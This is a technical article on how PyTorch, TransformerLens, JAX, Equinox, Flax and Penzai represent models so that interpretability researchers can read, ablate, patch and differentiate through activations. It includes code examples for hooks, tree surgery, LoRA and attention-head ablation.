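# Functional and JAX-based model representations for interpretability research

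## What interpretability experiments need from model code

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the explanation inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the field's aim as finding the components whose activations cause a given behaviour. An activation is an intermediate array that the model computes during a run, such as the output of a layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

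Ordinary model code returns the final output and discards the intermediate values because standard machine-learning infrastructure, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), usually serves training rather than the reverse engineering of trained models. In PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, researchers access the intermediate values by attaching hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls while the model runs. JAX, another Python library, works on functions without hidden state, so hooks fit it poorly. Several JAX libraries instead store the model as a data structure that researchers can print, search and rewrite.

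### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors pass through a series of blocks, each usually made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. A final step, the unembedding, turns the resulting vectors into logits, which are scores for every token that could come next.

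Each layer adds its output to a running total that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers before it. A researcher can therefore remove one layer's output without changing the earlier ones, but the later layers will then compute something different because their input has changed.

An attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. Each head computes a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$ for every token, mixes the value vectors according to a table of weights $A$, and projects the result back to the size of the stream:

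$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The table $A$ is the attention pattern. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the head's output at token $i$. To compute $A$, the head multiplies $x$ by two more matrices to get queries $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and keys $k_j = W_K x_j$. It then takes the dot product of each query with each key and applies a softmax, which makes every entry positive and each row sum to one.

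The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token's vector separately. It maps the vector to a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and then back to its original size.

Efficient code departs from this description by stacking the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix, which is faster. Elhage and colleagues show that the output equals the sum of the heads' separate contributions, but the fast version has no array that holds a single head's contribution. They expect such conflicts to be common, since the most efficient form of a computation is probably not the easiest for people to understand.

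### Read, overwrite, replace, differentiate

Some methods only need to read activations. The logit lens, for instance, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

Reading activations reveals correlations, but testing for causes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or component during a run, to see how the output changes. An ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zeros or a neutral value, such as its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Cirillo and colleagues patched a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. While running it on a recording of rain, they replaced the output of the first block's MLP layer with the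 output saved from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction flipped. Patching only the second or third block's MLP layer had the same effect, but patching later ones did not, so in this pair of recordings the early layers carry the information that determines the predicted class.

Such results are easy to over-interpret. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of ablation in a vision model, notes that results depend on the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution, choices that researchers often leave implicit. It also cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation changed the model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carries the feature. Careful experimenters will therefore run the same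 intervention many times with small variations, and code that makes each variation laborious is an obstacle.

Other experiments replace a whole component. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) gives the example of replacing an MLP layer with a linear approximation, which is simpler to analyse. Some fine-tuning methods similarly replace a linear layer with one that adds a small trainable correction.

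Finally, an experimenter may want to differentiate through a change. Activation patching costs one forward pass (one run from input to output) per component, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads needs 144 passes to test every head on a single pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. Let $f(x)$ be a component's activation in the run under study, $f(\tilde{x})$ the activation that would replace it, and $M$ a number computed from the model's output, such as the difference between two logits. The estimated effect of the patch is

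$$\Delta M = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \big(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it can be inaccurate when the two activations are far apart. It requires code that can compute the gradient with respect to an activation in the middle of the model, whereas training only requires gradients with respect to the weights.

### Modules and forward hooks in PyTorch

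A PyTorch model is an object. Its class inherits from `nn.Module`, its layers are attributes, and its `forward` method contains the computation. As PyTorch's *Module* explains, modules can contain other modules, so that a model forms a tree. Here is a single attention head, without the mask that language models use to hide later tokens from earlier ones, and with the customary scaling of the scores:

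```python
import torch
from torch import nn

class Head(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, d_model, d_head):
        super().__init__()
        self.W_Q = nn.Linear(d_model, d_head, bias=False)
        self.W_K = nn.Linear(d_model, d_head, bias=False)
        self.W_V = nn.Linear(d_model, d_head, bias=False)
        self.W_O = nn.Linear(d_head, d_model, bias=False)

    def forward(self, x):                        # x: [tokens, d_model]
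        q, k, v = self.W_Q(x), self.W_K(x), self.W_V(x)
        scores = q @ k.T / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5
        pattern = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1)
        return self.W_O(pattern @ v)
```

A forward hook is a function that the user registers on a module. Each time the module runs, PyTorch first executes `forward` and then calls the hook with three arguments: the module, its positional inputs and its output. If the hook returns nothing, the output stands. If it returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the output. The hook below does both jobs, saving the head's output and then ablating the head:

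```python
saved = {}

def zero_head(module, inputs, output):
    saved["head"] = output.detach()              # read
    return torch.zeros_like(output)              # overwrite

head = Head(d_model=8, d_head=4)
x = torch.randn(5, 8)                            # five tokens

handle = head.register_forward_hook(zero_head)
head(x)                                          # all zeros
handle.remove()
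head(x)                                          # the ordinary output again
```

Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. Until then the hook affects every run, including runs in later experiments, when the researcher may have forgotten about it. Replacing a component is simpler, since `head.W_V = other_layer` swaps the layer in place.

PyTorch hooks can't capture the attention pattern, because they give access only to the inputs and outputs of modules, and `pattern` is a local variable in the middle of `forward`. They can capture the queries, keys and values, which submodules output, and the product `pattern @ v`, which is the input of `W_O`. TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* argues more generally that weights are fairly easy to extract from common PyTorch implementations, but activations are much harder.

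### Hook points in TransformerLens

TransformerLens, an open-source library that the researcher Neel Nanda originally developed, closes the gap by adding modules that compute nothing. A hook point is an identity module, one that returns its input unchanged, at a named place in the model code. In the example above it takes two lines:

```python
self.hook_pattern = nn.Identity()                            # in __init__
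pattern = self.hook_pattern(torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1))   # in forward
```

The result of the run stays the same, but the pattern is now the output of a module, and an ordinary forward hook can read or replace it. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library adds two conveniences to PyTorch's own mechanism. Every hook point has a string name, so that a user can address it without walking through the module tree, and hooks can belong to a context that removes them on exit. Patching then takes a few lines:

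```python
name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"                # residual stream after block 5
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(source_prompt, names_filter=name)

def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, 4] = cache[name][:, 4]              # the fifth token only
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(other_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
```

The later blocks depend only on the residual stream, so overwriting it at every token, rather than at just one, would reproduce the output of the first run.

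`run_with_cache` returns the logits and a dictionary of activations, and `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for a single pass. Hooks that a user adds by hand remain until the user calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`. Backward hooks receive gradients, so they can be used for attribution patching. The names in the example follow the older `HookedTransformer` class, which uses one naming scheme for all architectures. The current default, `TransformerBridge`, names hook points after each architecture's own parts and accepts the old names in a compatibility mode.

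Hook points exist only where someone has written them into the code, which for `HookedTransformer` meant reimplementing the transformer. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes the tradeoff. A custom implementation gives every model the same interface, but each new architecture takes manual work and its numerical results can differ from the original's. Hooks on the original code keep its exact behaviour, but the user has to work with different names for every model.

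### Functions and trees in JAX

JAX looks much like NumPy, Python's standard library for arrays, with a set of transformations added. A transformation takes a function and returns a new function. JAX's *The Sharp Bits* limits these transformations to pure functions: everything a function uses must come in through its arguments, and everything it produces must leave through its return value. A JAX model therefore has no object with weights tucked away inside it. The weights are an argument like any other:

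```python
import jax

keys = jax.random.split(jax.random.key(0), 4)
params = {
    "W_Q": jax.random.normal(keys[0], (8, 4)),
    "W_K": jax.random.normal(keys[1], (8, 4)),
    "W_V": jax.random.normal(keys[2], (8, 4)),
    "W_O": jax.random.normal(keys[3], (4, 8)),
}

def head(params, x):                             # x: [tokens, 8]
    q, k, v = x @ params["W_Q"], x @ params["W_K"], x @ params["W_V"]
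    scores = q @ k.T / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5
    pattern = jax.nn.softmax(scores, axis=-1)
    return (pattern @ v) @ params["W_O"]
```

Even the random numbers come from explicit keys, because a generator with a hidden internal state would break the rule.

The rule exists because JAX traces a function before transforming it: it runs the function once on placeholders that have a shape and a data type but no contents, and records the operations. In an example from JAX's *Key concepts*, a compiled function that prints its argument, an array of five integers, prints `JitTracer(int32[5])` instead of the integers. The record is a jaxpr, a list of primitive operations with a letter for each intermediate value. A jaxpr of `head` contains the attention pattern under one of these letters, but nothing marks it as an attention pattern.

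Interpretability code often uses three JAX transformations. `jit` compiles the recorded operations and reuses the compiled program for later inputs of the same shapes and types, so Python code with a side effect, such as a hook that fills a dictionary, does not run on every call. `grad` returns a function that computes the gradient of a scalar output with respect to an argument, by default the first. `vmap` turns a function for one example into a function for a batch.

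```python
fast_head = jax.jit(head)
grads = jax.grad(lambda p, x: head(p, x).sum())(params, x)
outputs = jax.vmap(head, in_axes=(None, 0))(params, batch)   # same params, many x
```

`grad` differentiates a function with respect to its arguments. Attribution patching needs the gradient with respect to the pattern, which is not an argument of `head`, so the researcher has to rewrite `head` to take the pattern as an argument.

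The variable `grads` holds a dictionary with the same four keys as `params`. JAX can return the gradients in this form because `params` is a pytree, a nested container that JAX can split into its leaves and reassemble. According to JAX's *Pytrees*, lists, tuples and dictionaries are containers by default, users can register their own classes as containers, and anything else, such as an array, is a leaf. `jax.tree.map` applies a function to every leaf, so `jax.tree.map(lambda a: a.shape, params)` returns the shapes of all four matrices under their names.

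Data in this form is easy to change. To ablate the head, a researcher can make a second tree with zeros for the output matrix:

```python
ablated = {**params, "W_O": 0 * params["W_O"]}
head(ablated, x)                                 # all zeros
head(params, x)                                  # the ordinary output
```

The original is unchanged, so it needs no clean-up afterwards. But the same technique cannot patch an attention pattern, because the tree contains four matrices but not the softmax, the scaling or the order of the steps, which are all in the body of `head`. JAX libraries differ in which parts of a model they make visible as data and which they leave inside code that one can only run. Equinox puts the layers in the tree and keeps the steps in a method, while Penzai puts the steps in the tree as well. This difference largely determines what an experimenter can do with each library.

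## Equinox: a model stored as a callable tree

In the JAX example above, `head` and `params` are separate objects that the programmer has to keep matched by hand. A PyTorch class holds the weights and the forward pass together. *Equinox* (Kidger and Garcia, 2021) showed that a JAX model can do the same and still obey the rule about pure functions. Some earlier JAX libraries, such as Stax, kept the function and its parameters apart. Others, such as Haiku and Flax, let users write classes but, unlike Equinox, had to convert them into pure functions, which required their own versions of JAX's transformations.

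An Equinox model is an instance of a class. Its attributes hold the parameters $\theta$, and its `__call__` method computes the output. Python passes the instance to the method as the argument `self`, so the method is already a function of two arguments, $(\theta, x) \mapsto f_\theta(x)$. To keep it pure, Equinox makes instances immutable: once the model exists, an assignment such as `model.first = other_layer` raises an error. Here is a two-layer network:

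```python
from collections.abc import Callable
import equinox as eqx
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

class TwoLayer(eqx.Module):
    first: eqx.nn.Linear
    second: eqx.nn.Linear
    activation: Callable
    skip: bool = eqx.field(static=True)

    def __init__(self, key, skip=True):
        k1, k2 = jax.random.split(key)
        self.first = eqx.nn.Linear(2, 8, key=k1)
        self.second = eqx.nn.Linear(8, 2, key=k2)
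        self.activation = jax.nn.relu
        self.skip = skip

    def __call__(self, x):                       # x: one example, [2]
        out = self.second(self.activation(self.first(x)))
        return x + out if self.skip else out

model = TwoLayer(jax.random.key(0))
```

A class that inherits from `eqx.Module` becomes both a pytree and a dataclass, which is a Python class that declares its fields at the top. Equinox gives the `__call__` method no special status. A module can have several methods or none, in which case it is a container with named fields.

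### Flattening and rebuilding

JAX needs two functions for every container class: one takes an instance apart into its children, and the other puts it back together. Kidger and Garcia first write them out by hand for a class with one parameter, then let `eqx.Module` derive them from the list of fields. Applied to the network above, they give:

```python
leaves, treedef = jax.tree.flatten(model)
# leaves:  first.weight  (8, 2)
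#          first.bias    (8,)
#          second.weight (2, 8)
#          second.bias   (2,)
#          activation    the function jax.nn.relu
rebuilt = jax.tree.unflatten(treedef, leaves)
```

The `treedef`, or tree structure, records everything except the leaves: the classes, the names and order of the fields, and the value of `skip`. It includes `skip` because the class declares it as a static field.

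When JAX compiles the model, it flattens the instance, replaces each array with a placeholder, rebuilds the instance and runs `__call__` on it. Inside `__call__`, `self.first.weight` is therefore a placeholder, but `self.skip` is still an ordinary `True` or `False`, which Python can use to choose a branch. Gradients keep the model's structure, as they did for `params`, so the gradient of a loss with respect to a `TwoLayer` is another `TwoLayer`.

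Static fields suit settings such as the number of heads in an attention layer. According to Equinox's *Extra features*, programmers should rarely use them and almost never put an array in one, since `jit` and `grad` ignore static fields. Experimenters also need to be careful with them because tools that edit the tree's leaves and branches cannot reach static values.

### Leaves that are not arrays

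The activation function in `TwoLayer` is a leaf, but JAX cannot trace a function as an array or differentiate with respect to it, so passing the model to a function compiled with plain `jax.jit` raises an error. `jit` accepts integer arrays, but `grad` needs floating-point ones. A researcher may also want to hold some of the floating-point arrays fixed.

Equinox handles all these cases by splitting the tree before a transformation and joining it again inside:

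```python
params, static = eqx.partition(model, eqx.is_array)

def loss(params, static, x, y):
    model = eqx.combine(params, static)
    return jnp.mean((jax.vmap(model)(x) - y) ** 2)

grads = jax.grad(loss)(params, static, x, y)     # x, y: batches, [examples, 2]
```

Both halves are instances of `TwoLayer`. `params` holds the four arrays, `static` holds the activation function, and each has `None` where the other has a value. At each position, `combine` takes the first entry that is not `None`. The wrappers `eqx.filter_jit` and `eqx.filter_grad` do the splitting and joining automatically for any pytree, whether or not it contains a model.

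`partition` also accepts a tree of true and false values in place of a test such as `eqx.is_array`. The tree selects individual leaves, so an experimenter can take gradients for only one layer. PyTorch stores this choice on the tensors, in the `requires_grad` flag. Equinox takes the choice as an argument to `partition`, so no flag remains on the model to affect a later experiment.

### Surgery with `tree_at`

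Since the model is immutable, changing it means making a new one. `eqx.tree_at` takes a function that points to a place in the tree, the tree itself, and a replacement:

```python
# Swap a layer
new_layer = eqx.nn.Linear(2, 8, key=jax.random.key(1))
swapped = eqx.tree_at(lambda m: m.first, model, new_layer)

# Ablate the second layer by zeroing its weight and bias
ablated = eqx.tree_at(lambda m: (m.second.weight, m.second.bias),
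                      model, replace_fn=jnp.zeros_like)
```

The network adds its input to the output of the second layer, so `ablated(x)` returns `x`. Zeroing the weight alone would have left the bias in the output. The original `model` is unchanged, and the two versions share the arrays that were not replaced, because `tree_at` builds new containers without copying the arrays.

The pointing function may use only the tree's structure. In Equinox's source code, hosted on Gemfury, `tree_at` enforces this by running the function on the model and on a copy in which a wrapper hides each leaf, then raising an error if the two results do not correspond. The function can therefore select every linear layer, but not every weight matrix whose largest entry exceeds 1.

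`tree_at` also skips the class's constructor and any checks its author wrote for new instances. This lets users put anything into a tree, including `None` or a label, but it also lets mistakes through. A weight matrix of the wrong size usually causes an error when the model runs, but a bias with one entry where the layer needs eight does not. JAX broadcasts the single entry to all eight positions, and the experiment measures something other than what the user intended.

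The most useful replacement for interpretability is often a wrapper around the existing layer. This one multiplies a layer's output by a number:

```python
class Scaled(eqx.Module):
    layer: eqx.Module
    scale: jax.Array

    def __call__(self, x):
        return self.scale * self.layer(x)

scaled = eqx.tree_at(lambda m: m.first, model,
                     Scaled(model.first, jnp.array(1.0)))

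def metric(m, x):
    out = m(x)
    return out[0] - out[1]

x = jnp.array([1.0, 2.0])
grads = eqx.filter_grad(metric)(scaled, x)
grads.first.scale                                # one number
```

With the scale at 1 the network computes the same output as before, but the tree now contains a new leaf, and JAX can differentiate with respect to it. Write $f$ for the layer's output, $s$ for the scale and $M$ for the metric. The chain rule gives

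$$\left.\frac{dM}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f}\cdot f$$

Ablating the layer moves $s$ from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is minus this number. This is the attribution patching formula above with zero as the replacement activation. Any other replacement requires $\partial M/\partial f$ itself, which the experimenter can get with a wrapper that adds an array of zeros to the output instead of multiplying it by $s$. The experimenter can wrap every layer and get all the gradients from one backward pass, without changing the code of `TwoLayer`.

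Recording an activation is harder. A wrapper cannot store the output in one of its own fields, because the instance is immutable. It can pass the output to an outside function:

```python
class Recorded(eqx.Module):
    layer: eqx.Module
    save: Callable

    def __call__(self, x):
        out = self.layer(x)
        self.save(out)
        return out

log = []
recorded = eqx.tree_at(lambda m: m.first, model,
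                       Recorded(model.first, log.append))
recorded(x)                                      # log receives an array
eqx.filter_jit(recorded)(x)                      # log receives a placeholder
```

This works only without compilation, since `jit` runs such side effects only while tracing. The wrapper could instead return its record together with the output, but `TwoLayer.__call__` would then pass a pair to the activation function, which expects an array. The researcher would have to change every module between the wrapped layer and the top of the model to pass the record along.

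With a PyTorch version of `Scaled`, the same change is an assignment, `model.first = Scaled(model.first)`. To replace many layers, programmers usually loop over the modules and assign each new layer to its parent module, as in an adapter implementation on Hugging Face. The assignment is shorter than a call to `tree_at`, but it modifies the original model. To compare the two versions, a PyTorch user has to either save the old layer and restore it later or copy the model before changing it.

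### Low-rank adapters in Levanter

Levanter, the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' (CRFM) library for training language models, uses this kind of surgery on models with billions of parameters. Its layers come from Haliax, a companion library built on JAX and Equinox that names array dimensions (Stanford CRFM, *Levanter*, 2023).

The surgery serves LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small correction to it. For a matrix of size $m \times n$, the correction is the product of an $m \times r$ matrix $A$ and an $r \times n$ matrix $B$, where $r$ is typically 8 or 16. The new layer computes

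$$(W + AB)\,x = Wx + A(Bx)$$

Levanter's *LoRA* describes a function, `loraize`, that takes a model and returns a new one with a LoRA layer in place of each linear layer. A user can restrict the replacement with a pattern that Levanter matches against each layer's path from the root of the model. For instance, the pattern `.*\.attn\..*` selects the linear layers inside the attention layers of Levanter's GPT-2 implementation. The trainer then uses a tree of true and false values to update only $A$ and $B$. For Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, this leaves about 20 million of the more than 6.7 billion parameters to train. In Levanter's example, training them raised the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 13.3% to 25.2%.

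None of this required changing the code of Llama's layers. An interpretability researcher could in the same way find MLP layers in the tree and replace them with callable linear approximations. Quax, another JAX library, keeps each linear layer and replaces only its weight matrix with an object that represents $W + AB$ and behaves like an array.

### Two designs in Flax

Flax, Google's neural-network library for JAX, has tried two other ways of storing a model. In Flax Linen, which came out in 2020, a module describes the computation but holds no parameters. The user calls `init` with a sample input to create them, receives them as a separate nested dictionary, and passes them back in for every run. In Flax NNX, from 2024, the module is an ordinary mutable Python object that owns its parameters:

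```python
# Linen: block is a description, variables is a dictionary
variables = block.init(key, x)
y = block.apply(variables, x)

# NNX: block is one object with its parameters inside
block = Block(nnx.Rngs(0))
y = block(x)
block.linear = LoraLinear(block.linear, rank=5, rngs=rngs)
```

The Flax team gives several reasons for the change. Creating parameters late made Linen code concise, but modules behaved in ways that surprised Python programmers, and the implementation grew complicated. Linen modules are also hard to inspect, because a layer defined in the `setup` method does not exist until the module runs, so asking for `block.linear` raises an error. Surgery is affected most, because the user may find no layer to replace, and has to change the module and the dictionary separately and keep them consistent. In NNX, the last line of the example makes both changes at once. However, NNX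 users must state the input size of each layer, which Linen works out from the sample input.

Model surgery in NNX is more like PyTorch than like Equinox. Assigning a new layer overwrites the old one, so the original is no longer available for comparison. NNX also needs its own versions of `jit` and `grad` to track changes to mutable objects, which Equinox avoids by forbidding such changes. In return, NNX can express something that a plain tree cannot.

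### When two leaves are the same parameter

Many language models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In PyTorch or NNX, two layers can refer to the same parameter object, so any change to it affects both. An Equinox programmer can also assign one array to two fields, but when JAX flattens the model, it lists the leaves by position and does not record which ones were the same object. Rebuilding the tree after a transformation therefore produces two independent leaves.

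Suppose a loss $L(a, b)$ uses a shared matrix $w$ in both places, so that $a = b = w$. The correct gradient is the sum of two terms:

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

When the tree stores the shared matrix as two leaves, `grad` returns a separate gradient term for each. A training step then updates each copy with its own term, and the copies diverge. An intervention can also miss one copy, since zeroing a token's row in the embedding with `tree_at` leaves the unembedding unchanged. The researcher may intend this, but the same edit in PyTorch would change both.

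Equinox's remedy is to store the parameter only once. As Equinox's *Sharing layers* explains, `eqx.nn.Shared` takes a group of layers, a function that points to the duplicate and a function that fetches the original:

```python
shared = eqx.nn.Shared((embedding, unembedding),
                       where=lambda pair: pair[1].weight,
                       get=lambda pair: pair[0].weight)

embedding, unembedding = shared()                # inside __call__
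```

When the programmer creates `shared`, Equinox replaces the second matrix with a dummy value, 0. Calling `shared()` returns the layers with the first matrix in both places. The tree still contains only one matrix, and the fact that two layers use it is recorded in the code that fetches it. Inox, another JAX library, records this in the tree instead. It gives shared references the same tag, drops the repeats when flattening a model and restores them when rebuilding it. Penzai's first version also tracked shared parameters in the model's structure.

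Equinox also offers `eqx.tree_check`, which raises an error if the same layer appears twice in a tree. But it ignores repeated leaves, so it does not catch two different layers that share a weight array, as happens with the tied embedding.

### The attention pattern is not in the tree

All the edits so far changed a layer or a parameter. The attention head from the previous section shows what they cannot change. Written as an Equinox module, it looks like this:

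```python
class Head(eqx.Module):
    W_Q: jax.Array
    W_K: jax.Array
    W_V: jax.Array
    W_O: jax.Array

    def __call__(self, x):                       # x: [tokens, d_model]
        q, k, v = x @ self.W_Q, x @ self.W_K, x @ self.W_V
        scores = q @ k.T / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5
        pattern = jax.nn.softmax(scores, axis=-1)
        return (pattern @ v) @ self.W_O
```

The tree has the same four leaves as the dictionary `params`. A researcher can zero `W_Q`, which makes every score zero, so each token attends equally to every token, including itself. But `tree_at` cannot patch in the attention pattern from another input, because the softmax is still a line of code and no leaf holds its result. A wrapper can't do this either, because it has access only to the input and output of the whole head. The researcher has to write a new class with a different `__call__` and replace `Head`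 with it.

The model's developer can prevent this by adding a field, `softmax: Callable`, and calling `self.softmax(scores)` in the method. The softmax is then a leaf, and `tree_at` can replace it with a function that returns a saved pattern. The field serves as a hook point, which the developer has to add in advance.

Equinox's own attention layer happens to have a module that can be replaced to access the attention pattern. The layer's code on Gemfury computes the pattern in a helper function and then passes it through a child module for dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values to zero. The layer uses `vmap` to process the heads, so a replacement for the dropout module receives one head's pattern at a time and applies the same edit to every head. Storing parameters differently does not solve the problem. Flax also computes attention weights inside a function, and its documentation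 says to call that function directly to inspect them.

`tree_at` also cannot change the order of the two layers in `TwoLayer` or the addition of `x` to the output, because both are written in `__call__`. Penzai moves such steps into the tree by building models from combinators, which are layers that only route data between their children. In Johnson's design, these combinators make the forward pass part of the model's structure.

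## Penzai: putting the steps of the forward pass into the model object

Daniel Johnson of Google DeepMind designed Penzai for researchers who want to inspect and change models that they did not train. Its layers, like Equinox's modules, are immutable Python objects that JAX can handle as pytrees, but each layer does much less. A Penzai programmer splits the forward pass into small operations, makes each one a layer of its own, and connects them with combinators. Here is `TwoLayer` from the previous section in this style:

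```python
import dataclasses
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp
from penzai import pz

def affine(name, n_in, n_out):
    return pz.nn.Affine.from_config(
        name=name, init_base_rng=jax.random.key(0),
        input_axes={"features": n_in}, output_axes={"features": n_out})

model = pz.nn.Residual(pz.nn.Sequential([
    affine("first", 2, 8),
    pz.nn.Elementwise(jax.nn.relu),
    affine("second", 8, 2),
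]))

x = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.array([1.0, 2.0])).tag("features")
model(x)                                         # with the skip connection
model.delta(x)                                   # without it
```

`Sequential` runs its children in order. `Residual` has one child, `delta`, and adds its input to the child's output. Each `Affine` is a sequence of `Linear`, `RenameAxes` and `AddBias`, so even the bias is a separate layer.

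The skip connection is now an object that contains the rest of the network, so a researcher can remove it by replacing it with its child. To reorder the steps, the researcher builds a new `Sequential` from the same children. `tree_at` could not make either change to the Equinox version.

Penzai stores the weights in mutable `Parameter` objects. Several layers can hold the same `Parameter`, so an embedding and an unembedding can share one matrix without a helper like Equinox's `Shared`. Penzai also has state variables, which a layer can write to while the model runs.

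### The five children of an attention layer

Penzai's attention layer is a combinator too. Shortened slightly, Penzai's guide defines it like this:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Attention(pz.nn.Layer):
    input_to_query: pz.nn.Layer
    input_to_key: pz.nn.Layer
    input_to_value: pz.nn.Layer
    query_key_to_attn: pz.nn.Layer
    attn_value_to_output: pz.nn.Layer

    def __call__(self, x, **side):
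        q = self.input_to_query(x, **side)
        k = self.input_to_key(x, **side)
        v = self.input_to_value(x, **side)
        pattern = self.query_key_to_attn((q, k), **side)
        return self.attn_value_to_output((pattern, v), **side)
```

The class has no parameters and does no arithmetic, which it leaves to the five children. Johnson prints a block of Gemma 7B, an open-weights language model from Google, in which the children contain these steps:

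| Child | Input | Steps in Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| `input_to_query` | residual stream, after normalization | `Linear`, `ApplyRoPE`, `ConstantRescale` |
| `input_to_key` | the same | `Linear`, `ApplyRoPE` |
| `input_to_value` | the same | `Linear` |
| `query_key_to_attn` | queries and keys | `NamedEinsum`, `ApplyCausalAttentionMask`, `Softmax` |
| `attn_value_to_output` | attention pattern and values | `NamedEinsum`, `Linear` |

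`ApplyRoPE` rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. The first `NamedEinsum` takes the dot products of queries and keys. The mask then sets the scores of later tokens to about $-2.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero. The second `NamedEinsum` sums the values, weighted by the attention pattern.

`ConstantRescale` multiplies the queries by 0.0625, which is $1/\sqrt{256}$ for heads of size 256. The PyTorch `Head` in the first section scaled the scores instead. Both give the same attention pattern, but the final queries in this model are 16 times smaller than in code that scales the scores. This matters when comparing queries across codebases, and the model's printout lists the scaling step by name.

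The softmax, a line of code in the Equinox `Head`, is here a layer inside `query_key_to_attn`, and the attention pattern is its output. A researcher can therefore put another layer after it. The one below multiplies each head's pattern by a number, and setting one of the numbers to zero ablates that head:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class ScaleHeads(pz.nn.Layer):
    scale: pz.nx.NamedArray                      # one number per head

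    def __call__(self, pattern, **side_inputs):
        return pattern * self.scale

# attn: an Attention layer from Gemma 7B, with 16 heads
scale = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.ones(16).at[3].set(0)).tag("heads")
edited = dataclasses.replace(attn, query_key_to_attn=pz.nn.Sequential(
    [attn.query_key_to_attn, ScaleHeads(scale)]))
```

With a pattern of zeros, head 3 adds nothing to the layer's output, and the other 15 heads work as before. Replacing the dropout module in Equinox's attention layer could not target a single head this way. Penzai's selector system, `pz.select`, lets users make such edits anywhere in a model without rebuilding each parent by hand.

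### The conventions and their reasons

An inserted layer like `ScaleHeads` works because all Penzai layers have the same signature. Each takes one main input, which is usually the previous layer's output and can be a tuple such as `(q, k)`. Layers receive other information, such as token positions or random keys, as keyword arguments that Johnson calls side inputs. Combinators pass all side inputs to every child, and each layer ignores those it does not use. If a mask were a second main input, any layer inserted before the one that uses the mask would have to accept it and pass it on.

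Penzai also discourages Python conditionals in `__call__`. A printout of the Equinox `TwoLayer` includes `skip=True`, but a reader has to open the source code to find out what that does. When a Penzai layer has only one path through it, the reader can see from the printout which steps run.

Penzai applies configuration choices while building the model, by convention in a class method called `from_config` that takes the settings and creates the layers. Penzai's guide gives the example of an MLP built with layer sizes `[8, 32, 32, 8]` and the activation function `jax.nn.gelu`. The finished object stores neither setting as a field of its own. It has five children, three `Affine` layers with two `Elementwise` layers between them, and a plain `Sequential` with the same children would behave identically. If the MLP did store `gelu` in a field and a researcher replaced both `Elementwise` layers,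 the field would contradict the edited model.

For the same reason, Penzai layers usually do not define their own `__init__`. The constructor Python generates takes the fields as arguments, so `dataclasses.replace` could rebuild the attention layer above without going through its configuration again.

Penzai defines a separate class for each mode in which a model can run. Language models generate text one token at a time, and recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step is wasteful. Many implementations have a flag that turns on a cache. Penzai instead has a second combinator, `KVCachingAttention`, which manages the cache, so `Attention` needs no caching code. Its method `from_uncached` builds a caching layer from the children of an existing `Attention` layer and leaves those children unchanged. A researcher who has inserted `ScaleHeads` can therefore switch to the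 caching version and sample text from the model with head 3 ablated.

### GPT-NeoX and Llama as two arrangements

Penzai's transformer implementation builds several model families from one set of parts. Two of the families, GPT-NeoX and Llama, differ in how their blocks connect attention and MLP. GPT-NeoX, the architecture of GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models, gives both layers the same input. Penzai's *build_gpt_neox_block* states the formula:

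$$y = x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)) + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))$$

The two normalizations have separate parameters. Llama adds the attention output to the residual stream before the MLP reads from it, and it uses RMSNorm, a simpler normalization:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)), \qquad y = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

With the contents of each layer left out, the formulas translate into combinators as follows:

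```python
# GPT-NeoX: attention and MLP side by side
TransformerBlock([
    Residual(BranchAndAddTogether([
        Sequential([LayerNorm, Attention]),
        Sequential([LayerNorm, TransformerFeedForward]),
    ])),
])

# Llama: one after the other
TransformerBlock([
    Residual(Sequential([RMSLayerNorm, Attention])),
    Residual(Sequential([RMSLayerNorm, TransformerFeedForward])),
])
```

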